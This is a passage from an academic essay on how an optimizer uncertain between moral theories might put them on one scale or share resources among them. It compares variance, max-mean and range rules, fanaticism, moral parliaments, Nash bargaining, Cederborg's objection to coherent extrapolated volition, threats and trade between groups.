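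But a change in the choice matters more, by a candidate's own standard, when the gap between the two options is large. The expected gain is the chance of a change times the size of the gap. Since that chance is proportional to the gap, the expected gain is proportional to the squared gap, which averages twice the variance for two randomly chosen options. The variance rule therefore gives each candidate the same expected gain from a small increase in credence.

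This kind of equality holds only before anyone knows what the other candidates recommend. An optimizer that knows its three candidates exactly may still give C nothing, whichever rule it uses. The variance rule also does not guarantee equality in any particular decision, where one candidate may have much more at stake than another.

The principle of equal say is also open to objection. Fairness is something we owe to people, and it is unclear why giving a theory too little influence would be unfair. If much more really is at stake on one candidate, rescaling it to match the others gives up expected value. The authors disagree about whether equal say is evidence of how theories actually compare. They suggest that the variance rule might instead restrain theories with extreme stakes, or provide a scale where no true one exists. If it does either, the loss computed from the blend partly reflects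 the rule, as well as the agent's ignorance.

### What an ignorant agent would pay

In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong gives a different reason for choosing a rule. He describes the gap between the best and the average score as exactly what an agent completely ignorant of its own utility function would gain by learning it. The agent would otherwise act at random and expect the average score, but once it knew the function it would get the best one.

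The ten-option case supports this, provided the agent knows nothing about how the options rank. Suppose it knows that one option scores 1 and the other nine score 0, but not which one scores 1. Whatever it chooses, its expected score is 0.1. Learning which option scores 1 raises this to 1, so the knowledge is worth 0.9. If five options score 1, the knowledge is worth 0.5. The max-mean rule makes these gaps equal, so it assigns every candidate the same loss from complete ignorance of how that candidate ranks the options.

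An optimizer with definite candidates knows much more than this. With credences of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, on the original scale, it would choose one of B's options and expect a score of 0.6. Learning which candidate is true would raise its expected score by 0.4. Averaging the gaps of 0.9 and 0.5 by credence gives 0.66, which overestimates this gain because the optimizer would not have chosen at random. If one of the four worthless options became a hybrid good that scored 1 on both candidates, learning which is true would add nothing, but the gaps would still be 0.8 and 0.4.

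Armstrong extends the idea in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, which treats most normalization rules as ways to value a switch from one outcome to another. The range rule values the switch from the worst possible decisions to the best. He finds the max-mean rule more appealing because an agent's job is to improve on a random policy, and because a rule that counts the worst case might expose the agent to extortion. But in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he concedes that a "random policy" is not well defined. A policy can be random only relative to a list of options and a set of probabilities.

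### Which options count

The variance rule has the same problem. Suppose the agent in the ten-option case discovers a copy of X that differs only in the colour of ink on the paperwork. With eleven options, X scores 1.04 and B's options score 1.20, so the rule no longer picks X. With a second copy, the scores are 0.92 and 1.22. The copies increase the share of options that satisfy A, which raises A's variance and so lowers its weight. Only the range rule is unaffected by copying.

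Armstrong is more worried about a related flaw. Suppose the score of one of an agent's candidates depends only on a yes-or-no choice, with one option scoring 0 and the other 1. Two equally likely policies give a variance of 0.25. Now let the agent see, before choosing, whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected, with both equally likely. The agent can choose differently in each case, so there are now four policies, with expected scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The variance falls to 0.125. If the star's colour has no bearing on the choices that determine another candidate's score, the first candidate's relative weight rises by 41% because of a detail that counts towards neither candidate's score. The range, max-mean and mean-min rules do not have this flaw.

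Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight the options by the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. If that prior divided X's original weight among its copies, adding copies would change nothing. This answers the objection only if the prior distinguishes copies from other options. Even then, two agents with different priors would scale the same values differently.

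The prior has a large effect when the optimizer can arrange matter in any way. Suppose every arrangement is equally probable, and each candidate gives a score of 1 to a tiny fraction *f* of them and 0 to the rest. A candidate's standard deviation is then about √*f*, so variance normalization gives a candidate satisfied by one arrangement in a trillion a thousand times the weight of one satisfied by one in a million. With a uniform prior, normalization therefore favours values that are hard to satisfy, whereas an unnormalized blend favours values on which high scores are easy to get.

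A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests using a more relevant set of probabilities, found by picking a candidate at random and taking its favourite option. Suppose we pick each candidate with probability equal to our credence in it. In the ten-option case, X then gets a probability of 0.4, B's options share 0.6, and the four options that neither candidate favours get zero. Both candidates have a variance of 0.24, so B's options win, and adding copies of X makes no difference.

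The same reader first proposed giving a dollar, or a galaxy for a cosmic optimizer, the same value on every view. This fails when a candidate view has diminishing returns. The less the agent spends on that view, the more an extra dollar is worth on it, so the rule reduces the view's weight and the agent spends even less, possibly until it spends nothing.

#### One scale or many

An agent could also choose a new scale for each decision, using only the options then available, as Lockhart's version of the range rule does. Hedden objects that this makes every decision equally important on every view. His example is a decision whether to create ten billion people on another planet who would be less happy than people on Earth by about the discomfort of a hangnail. Under Lockhart's rule, this decision cannot matter more on the total view than on the average view.

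Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any rule of this kind can also make an agent choose in cycles. In their example, three theories score options A, B and C as follows.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every rule treats all the theories' preferences as equally strong, so the agent chooses the option favored by the theories with more total credence. It chooses B over A with 0.7 of the credence, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6, so its choices form a circle. If it keeps the scale in the table for every decision, the expected scores are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and it consistently ranks C first, B second and A third.

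A permanent scale is harder to use because an agent has to know roughly where each option falls among all the options it might ever face. The authors reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure that anyone can follow. This defence is weaker if the aim is to build an optimizer that acts on the result.

### When the universe turns out to be larger

The scale used in earlier sections, from an empty universe to the best attainable outcome, also has a fault. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best attainable future over a billion times better, so dividing by the new maximum cuts the value of one good solar system to less than a billionth of its former level. On a view that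 saturates within the solar system, that value stays the same.

Someone choosing between two projects of known size would therefore now give the unbounded view almost no weight, just because the universe turned out to be bigger. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, and they object to using the range from worst to best for the same reason. A variance rule avoids the problem if its prior over outcomes stays fixed. If the prior were updated to include the newly discovered galaxies, the standard deviation on the unbounded view would also grow, and the view would again lose weight.

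To show how much the scale can matter, they compare two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The agent divides its credence equally among the three utilitarian views from their earlier example. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the other two outcomes have the following values under each view.

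| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

If we leave these scores as they are and treat the near-best future as the best and dystopia as the worst, the blend gives the safe option 0.53 and the ambitious option −333. Almost all of the difference comes from the view with no lower bound. If we instead rescale the views so that each has the same range from worst to best, that view's scores shrink by a factor of about 5,000 relative to the others. The ambitious option then scores slightly higher than the safe one, 0.17 to 0.14.

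Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so the worst future should score the same on both. They therefore multiply the unbounded view's scores by 10,000. Good futures seem to have the same value on the two bounded views, so those views' scores stay as they are. The safe option now scores 167 and the ambitious one 1,667. With the variance rule, they find the two options almost equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead.

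They conclude that the fairest scales give the unbounded view higher stakes in choices between good futures. If so, the mixture behaves much like a linear value even when most of the credence is on saturating ones, and the optimizer's loss depends mainly on how well it serves the linear values in the mixture.

The effect of the variance rule, however, depends on the prior. In the earlier example, an optimizer divides 20 billion galaxies between a linear view and a saturating view, which gets 99% of its possible value from its first galaxy. If every division is equally probable, the saturating view scores almost 1 in nearly all of them, so its standard deviation is only about 0.000002, compared with 0.29 for the linear view. The variance rule then gives the saturating view about 120,000 times as much relative weight as before. A prior that included many futures confined to one planet could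 have the opposite effect.

The best division of the galaxies would hardly change. The saturating view would get eight galaxies on the new scale instead of the six it got on the old one, because on that view each extra galaxy adds only a hundredth as much value as the one before. The scale matters far more when the optimizer has to gamble. Accepting a small risk of losing everything for a large gain on the linear view could be an excellent bet on one scale and a terrible one on another.

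### Large populations and fanaticism

Greaves and Ord show that, on any fixed scale, an agent that maximizes expected moral value increasingly sides with the total view as the number of possible lives grows, however little credence it has in that view.

The simplest case is adding one person, with a wellbeing of 10, to a population of *N* people whose average is 50. On the total view, this adds 10 however large the population is. On the average view, it subtracts 40/(*N* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. An agent with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view that takes both views' numbers at face value should add the person once the population reaches about 400. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a million would raise this threshold to about 400 million. Rescaling cannot remove the threshold unless the scale varies with the population.

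Greaves and Ord also check whether this happens at realistic sizes. They compare the total view with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and assume helping an existing person has the same value on both. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people per century, and the present generation could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its wellbeing. The expected gain is a tenth of one generation's total wellbeing, or 100 times the sacrifice. The net benefit on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify it.

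The space settlement example assumes 100,000 new planets that each last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If launching the settlements lowers the present generation's wellbeing by 10%, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to one.

The argument can also oppose expansion. On critical-level views, adding a life makes things worse if its wellbeing is below some positive threshold, and this effect does not shrink as the population grows. Credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with threshold *t* has the same effect as 50% in a single view with threshold *t*/5. If the new lives would be mediocre enough to fall below *t*/5, the combined view could oppose settlement as strongly as it would otherwise favour it.

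When rival values are put on one scale, an agent's expected loss can be small even if it is almost sure it is choosing wrongly. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the person-affecting view, and chooses to settle the 100,000 planets. It is 99% confident that this is a mistake. But on the scale Greaves and Ord use, the stakes, weighted by credence, are a million on the total view and about 1 on the person-affecting view, so the expected loss is about a millionth of the attainable value. Most people would not be reassured by this that the agent can manage without knowing the true values.

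Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for cases where a view with tiny credence controls a decision because it assigns enormous stakes. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example, someone has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and the rest in a view that agrees about the value of saving lives, but forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views are compared on the natural scale, where saving a life has the same value in both, this person should not lie even to save billions of lives.

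The variance rule limits the influence of the near-absolutist view. Suppose that half of the person's possible options involve a lie, and that the number of lives saved varies among them with a standard deviation of a million. On the near-absolutist view, the ban on lying accounts for almost all of the variation in value, so a lie lowers an option's value by about two standard deviations. If the person gives that view a credence of one in a million, the utilitarian value of saving more than two lives outweighs the lie. But a fixed scale equalizes only typical stakes, so a rare option with a large enough value on an unbounded view can still dominate.

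Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind count against maximizing expected moral value. No one should act on a minute credence that it is good to set cats on fire, however good the act would be if that view were true. They compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. But people sensibly insure their homes against events that are well under 1% likely, so any change to the theory should affect only the most extreme combinations of low probability and high stakes. They think the total view deserves a credence of at least about 1%, which makes their extinction and settlement cases more like insurance.

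Greaves and Ord are less confident about the repugnant conclusion, the total view's implication that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives. If the population can be as large as we like, maximizing expected moral value leads to nearly the same conclusion at any credence in the total view above zero. They think it is much more reasonable to reject the method because of this result than because of the milder cases, but they do not argue against readers who would reject it because of those too.

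### When the expected value does not exist

The loss formulas also require that the expected values exist. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that they may not exist on views that simply add up the value of all lives.

His simplest illustration is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. The probability of taking *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in this order, their sum approaches 0.69. If we add two positive terms for each negative one, the sum approaches 1.04, and other orders can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes some chance of playing it.

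The far future might be similar. In Wilkinson's model, life spreads into clusters that the expansion of space eventually carries out of one another's reach. Each cluster may found new ones or die out, and no single catastrophe can destroy them all. The chance that the future's value exceeds a given amount only roughly halves when that amount quadruples, so larger and larger futures contribute more and more to the expected value. Because the average life could be good or bad, the positive and negative contributions are both infinite, and their sum is undefined.

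Current physics implies a limit of 20 billion reachable galaxies, but even a tiny credence that growth could continue past that limit leaves the whole expectation undefined. Wilkinson concludes that an additive view with ordinary expected value theory could not rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good.

A blend that gives any weight to such a view would have the same problem. Normalizing by variance would not fix this, because a function with no mean has no variance either. If the mean exists but the variance is infinite, dividing by the standard deviation would give the view no weight. Bounded views always have an expected value, so only unbounded views have this problem.

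One way out is to make utility rise ever more slowly as futures get better, and fall ever more slowly as they get worse. This makes the expected value defined again, but it gives up neutrality about risk. Wilkinson prefers to keep that neutrality and defines an "invariant value" instead. We arrange a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, ignore an equally small probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. The invariant value is the limit of this result, if there is one, as the ignored portions shrink to zero. A gamble that is symmetric around zero gets a value of zero, as it intuitively should. To compare two options, we arrange the outcomes of each from worst to best, take the difference at each point, and apply the same procedure to those differences.

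The repair violates independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which is better. It also implies that if, in his model, the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. So this way of keeping risk neutrality leads back to a strong form of fanaticism.

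### Whether values can be compared at all

All of these rules assume there is a good reason to adopt one scale, which Hedden doubts. As a population grows, the total view must at some point start to outweigh the average view, and he sees nothing in either view that determines at what size this happens.

The cases where the total and average views agree support infinitely many ways of putting them on one scale. Both views rank worlds with only one person in the same way, so we could give those worlds the same scores on both. But the views also agree about how to rank worlds that each contain two equally happy people. If the two people have a wellbeing of 10 each, the average view gives 10 and the total view gives 20, so we would have to halve the total view's scores to make them match. For worlds with a hundred equally happy people, we would have to divide the total view's scores by a hundred.

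Another proposal, from Jacob Ross and Stefan Riedener, is to infer the scale from judgements about what to do when unsure which moral view is right. If someone should avoid veal whenever their credence in a strict view of animal ethics exceeds about 1%, then roughly a hundred times as much is at stake on that view as on its rival. Hedden replies that he has few such judgements and wanted the theory to provide them.

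Greaves and Ord describe some more hopeful positions. Some pairs of views share enough content to suggest a single scale. The total and person-affecting views, for example, differ on who counts but agree on what is good for them. A theory may also come in many versions that rank everything the same way but assign different stakes. An agent would then divide its credence among the versions. This makes comparisons meaningful but leaves open how much credence each version deserves.

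Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid the problem in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) by dividing credence among hypotheses that are not whole theories, so that theories don't have to be compared. In a reply, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Aboodi argues that the value comparisons in Carr's method still need to be justified, because the difficulty isn't specific to theories. Aboodi still thinks the method can be put into practice.

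An optimizer has to make trade-offs between values even if it refuses to compare them. As Armstrong notes, choosing an outcome on the Pareto frontier amounts to maximizing some weighted sum of the candidates' scores, so an optimizer that gives ten galaxies to A and one to B has in effect chosen a scale. Armstrong's point does not answer Hedden's question of what could justify one set of weights over another.

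Some conclusions about the loss hold even if nothing can put the candidate values on one scale. For each candidate, an outcome's shortfall from the best one can be measured as a fraction of the gap between that best outcome and an empty universe. This fraction does not depend on the candidate's unit. The overall fraction lost is a weighted average of these shortfalls, and changing the scale changes only the weights. In the running example, putting four fifths of the resources into the hybrid good and one fifth into C scored 0.56 on A, 0.64 on B and 0.20 on C, so the fraction lost is between 36% and 80% on any scale. If an optimizer could reach 90% of the best on every candidate, it would lose at most a tenth of the attainable value, without needing a common scale.

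## Sharing by bargaining or voting

An optimizer doesn't need a common scale if it follows a rule that gives every candidate some share of the outcome. Such a rule uses only the credences and each candidate's own ranking of gambles. Philosophers have borrowed several of these rules from politics and economics, where people with different goals must choose one course of action.

### The moral parliament

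In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom suggests that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on other matters in exchange for the donations.

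Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large bloc then has a reason to bargain with a small one. The parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, so it never has to act on an unlucky draw.

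Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with the example of Kira choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs' welfare also matters but clams' does not, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% credence in a rule against eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pork pie, but the linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the lentil curry, which many delegates do not rank first but none strongly opposes.

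In the running example, the result depends on whether the delegates make a deal. Suppose again that the candidates are linear and that resources devoted to one are worthless to the others. C's 20 delegates believe they have a 20% chance of getting the whole universe, which, for a linear value, is as good as a guaranteed fifth of it. So neither they nor the delegates for A and B gain anything by agreeing to divide the galaxies 50:30:20. If they all vote for their own projects, A gets the most votes and takes everything. With even slightly diminishing returns, they would all prefer the division to the lottery.

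Adding the hybrid good that scores 0.7 on A and 0.8 on B does not help C. The delegates for A and B would agree to vote for it, and it would win 80 votes to 20. The parliament would then make the same choice as maximizing the blend, and C would get nothing, although its delegates thought they had a one-in-five chance.

Newberry and Ord see the parliament's ability to find compromises as an advantage. Suppose one option is excellent on A and barely acceptable on B, and another is the reverse. If the frontier curves inward, the blend never picks an option that is fairly good on both, whatever the credences and the scale. But if the values are linear, some split of the galaxies between the two extreme projects is then better than this compromise on both A and B, so the optimizer has no reason to choose the compromise.

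### Nash bargaining and minimax regret

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. They treat each theory as a bargainer with a fallback, which is the score it would get if the bargaining failed. If *dᵢ* is candidate *i*'s fallback, the formula selects the outcome *x* with the largest value of

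Π (*Vᵢ*(*x*) − *dᵢ*)^*pᵢ*.

We take each candidate's gain over its fallback, raise it to the power of that candidate's credence, and multiply the results. Doubling one candidate's unit multiplies the product by the same factor for every outcome, so the choice does not depend on the units.

Suppose the fallback is 0 for all three candidates in the exclusive linear case. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, Σ *pᵢ* log *sᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is candidate *i*'s share. A small increase in that share raises the sum at a rate of *pᵢ*/*sᵢ*. At the best division, this rate must be equal for all candidates, so each candidate's share equals its credence. The result is again the 50:30:20 split, with an expected value of 0.38.

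The minimax regret rule ignores the credences. An outcome's regret for a candidate is how far it falls short of the best outcome for that candidate, and the rule picks the outcome whose largest regret is smallest. Here a candidate with share *s* has a regret of 1 − *s*, so the candidate with the smallest share has the largest regret. The rule therefore gives each candidate a third, for an expected value of 0.33. Multiplying each regret by the candidate's credence before comparing them would make the credences count.

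| Rule | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Expected value | Hedging premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the blend | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, weighted by credence | 61.3% | 35.5% | 3.2% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Nash bargaining, weighted by credence | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Minimax regret | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Maximizing the blend leaves a 50% chance that the result is worthless. Guaranteeing each set of values a modest share avoids this, and gives up much less expected value than the last two rules do. If B and C each get a tenth of the galaxies and A gets the rest, the expected value is 0.45, which is 0.05 less than from maximizing the blend.

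The expected value lost to a guarantee also shrinks quickly when returns diminish, so the loss is large only when values are close to linear. If each candidate's value is its share raised to a power *a*, the Nash formula still makes the shares equal to the credences, because the power only multiplies the logarithm by a constant. With *a* = 0.5, the expected value is 0.607, compared with 0.616 for the blend. With *a* = 0.1, the difference is about 0.0001.

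Minimax regret has a serious defect. If the optimizer adds a fourth exclusive candidate with a credence of one in a million, the rule gives that candidate a quarter of the universe, and the expected value falls to about 0.25. The Nash formula would give it a millionth of the universe.

The Nash formula's result can depend on how an agent groups its decisions. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, and a common-sense view, which slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If she takes the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each under the formula, and her expected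 score is 0 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

Newberry and Ord find a related problem with the parliament, whose choices can form a cycle if it settles one question at a time. Both methods work best when a single decision covers everything. This is unmanageable for a person, but less so for an optimizer that can plan how to use all its galaxies at once.

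### What could justify the premium

#### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather divide their donations between two causes than give everything to one, even when they are unsure which does more good. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, discusses a method that gives each moral theory resources in proportion to one's credence in it, then lets the theories bargain. Because this method starts from proportional shares, it cannot justify them.

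The Nash formula seems to offer a reason, because maximizing the expected logarithm of the gains is a form of risk aversion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it is an odd form. Under each theory, a gamble is worth its expected value, so the formula gives a 50:30:20 division of the universe the same score as a lottery that gives all of it to A, B or C with those probabilities. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing the blend is better than Nash bargaining.

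An optimizer could avoid this by being averse to risk about the final result. For example, it could maximize the expected square root of the true value, which would rule out the lottery. It would then divide the galaxies as if each candidate's value were the square root of its share, giving A 66%, for a premium of about 0.08. However, each value function already reflects how good any gamble is under its theory. If the optimizer took square roots even when it was certain of A, it would turn down gambles that are better under A. If it took square roots only when unsure which theory was true, it would need a reason to treat moral risk differently from other risks.

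#### Distrust of the credences

An optimizer might hedge because it thinks its credences could be wrong in a direction it cannot predict and so cannot correct for. Suppose it knows only that an amount *e* of its probability might belong on different candidates, and it wants to maximize its worst-case expected value.

If A gets everything, the worst case is 0.5 − *e*. With equal shares, the expected value is a third whatever the true probabilities are. The 50:30:20 division has a worst case of 0.38 − 0.3*e*, which is never the highest of the three. Giving A everything is therefore the safest policy until *e* reaches about 0.17, and equal shares are the safest after that. So hedging is justified here only when we distrust the credences enough to ignore them altogether.

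#### Fairness between people

The case for sharing, despite the loss it involves, is much stronger when the candidates are the values of different people. A single agent that gives C nothing may be making a mistake, but it is not treating anyone unfairly, because C is only a hypothesis. If a fifth of humanity holds C and gets nothing, those people have reason to complain of unfairness.

Disagreement between people also changes what the premium means. A single agent has one set of credences, by which a proportional split lowers expected value by 0.12. People who are certain of C would say that giving everything to A has no value and that the split gains a fifth of the maximum value. They and the supporters of A share no expected value that the split could lower. Group sizes are not credences either, since the number of people who hold a view may be poor evidence of whether it is true.

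I think a single agent therefore has little reason to accept a large loss on linear values. An agent that acts for many people does have a reason to accept it, but should count the loss as something given up to treat them fairly, since it does not make the agent more likely to be right.

### How the fallback decides the result

When groups bargain, the fallback is what each would actually do without an agreement, but when theories "bargain" inside one agent, someone has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, the result of doing nothing, or a "random dictator" lottery, in which the chance of picking a theory's top-ranked outcome equals the agent's credence in that theory.

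In the exclusive linear case, the Nash formula gives each candidate its fallback plus a share of the remainder proportional to its credence. Suppose C would keep 40% of the galaxies without a deal, while A and B would get nothing. C then receives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52%, although it is the least likely candidate.

If the fallback is terrible for one theory, bargaining can give everything to a rival with tiny credence. Suppose a theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0 to its rival's favourite and −100 to the fallback. The rival has 1% credence and assigns 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other two options. The formula chooses the rival's favourite, because switching to the likelier theory's favourite would raise that theory's gain over the fallback only from 100 to 101 but cut the rival's gain from 1 to 0.

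#### Cederborg's objection

The choice of fallback matters for Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a very advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments, to the extent that their wishes agreed. One version settles disagreements through a parliament with delegates for every living person.

Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects that this version would give enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that all heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. The delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so the heretics' delegates see a small chance of that punishment. They will agree to vote for a lesser punishment that is certain if they prefer it to taking that chance. The lesser punishment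 can still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, a random-dictator lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would be better off giving up the entire future in return for not being harmed.

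How much the 1% would get depends on what else they want. Suppose they would value controlling all the resources, without harming anyone, half as much as creating hell. With group sizes as weights, the Nash formula would then give them only about 3% of the resources. But if they want exactly the opposite of what everyone else wants, no outcome is better than the lottery for both sides, so any agreement would be worth −0.01 to the majority.

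Changing the fallback does not fully solve the problem of exact opposites. If the fallback is an empty universe, every improvement for one side is a loss for the other, so the universe stays empty. Any rule that lets each party insist on its fallback gives a tiny group with opposite values a veto. Maximizing the blend avoids this, because between exact opposites measured in the same unit, it follows the side with more weight. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, an optimizer would create what the first side considers heaven.

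Cederborg proposes instead to limit which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless it expressed concern for her wellbeing or she approved of counting it. The fanatics would then have nothing to bargain with. He points out that removing only the imaginary lottery would create a different danger, because any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. His rule is harder to apply to moral theories, because many of them are about nature, equality or total happiness rather than particular people.

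### Threats

Cederborg's fanatics want to punish people, but groups can also threaten harm that they do not want for its own sake. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

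Even rare threats could destroy much of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that the groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They say there is little public research on threats, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

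If carried-out threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a mostly great future to be likely only on views that put an upper bound on value, weigh goods and bads jointly, and do not count bads much more heavily than goods. If people can prevent such threats, they expect a mostly great future to be unlikely only on the linear views.

When a single optimizer maximizes the blend, its candidate values cannot threaten one another, because value functions do not make plans. The optimizer would create this problem if it simulated a negotiation and let the simulated parties make threats. Other agents could still threaten it.

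### Trade between groups

Voluntary trade can give groups with different values much of what a good compromise would. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the sellers would rather have the money. Similarly, in a moral trade, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better.

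Groups in a spacefaring civilisation could trade because they value different places, have different attitudes to risk, or want their resources at different times. One group might want planets near home, while another would accept distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled. Advanced AI could also find deals that people would miss and make contracts easier to enforce.

Trade can produce a near-best future only if someone with resources holds the right values and acts on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that one person in a million could be enough. That is plausible if the right values differ from most people's in ways that allow a deal that requires little sacrifice. But if the right values are linear, their supporters have to compete with everyone else who wants as many galaxies as possible, including people who want them for selfish reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly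 guess that altruists' share of people with linear preferences would be about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, then about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be.

The timing of a bargain can matter too. Today many people might settle for goods that quickly satisfy them. Once they are rich enough to have all those goods, any further bargaining will be about their linear preferences, which are much harder to satisfy together.

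#### MacAskill's estimate

In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), MacAskill said that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised this estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after examining them more closely.

The possibility of trade is an important part of the case for the higher figure, since Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it the most likely route to a near-best future. But MacAskill's estimate also reflects the chance that people's moral views will converge, and the risks of concentrated power, bad collective decisions and threats. The estimate is an overall judgement, not a calculation, so we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from trade.

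The estimate implies an expected loss of 90–95%, but some of that loss would come from people who do not try to do good or who fight over resources, rather than from ignorance about which values are right. An optimizer that maximized the blend could avoid those losses and still lose a great deal through that ignorance.

#### A larger gain from trade

Groups with linear values can gain far more by funding a good that they all value a little, as in the earlier example of a million galaxy owners. In the source of that example, the February 2026 Forethought essay *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor also model 10 billion people who share $100 trillion. They can spend it on basic needs, on simulations of themselves or on a shared good, such as new flourishing civilisations. Each person values a dollar spent on their own simulations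 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone decides separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone coordinates | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination changes the result because each dollar a person contributes brings $10 billion in total to the shared good, which more than makes up for how little they value it. One selfish ruler would spend nothing on it, because no one else would be contributing alongside them.

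Real groups would find this harder, because each person would prefer to let the others contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If only 90% must sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. People might even change their values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods.

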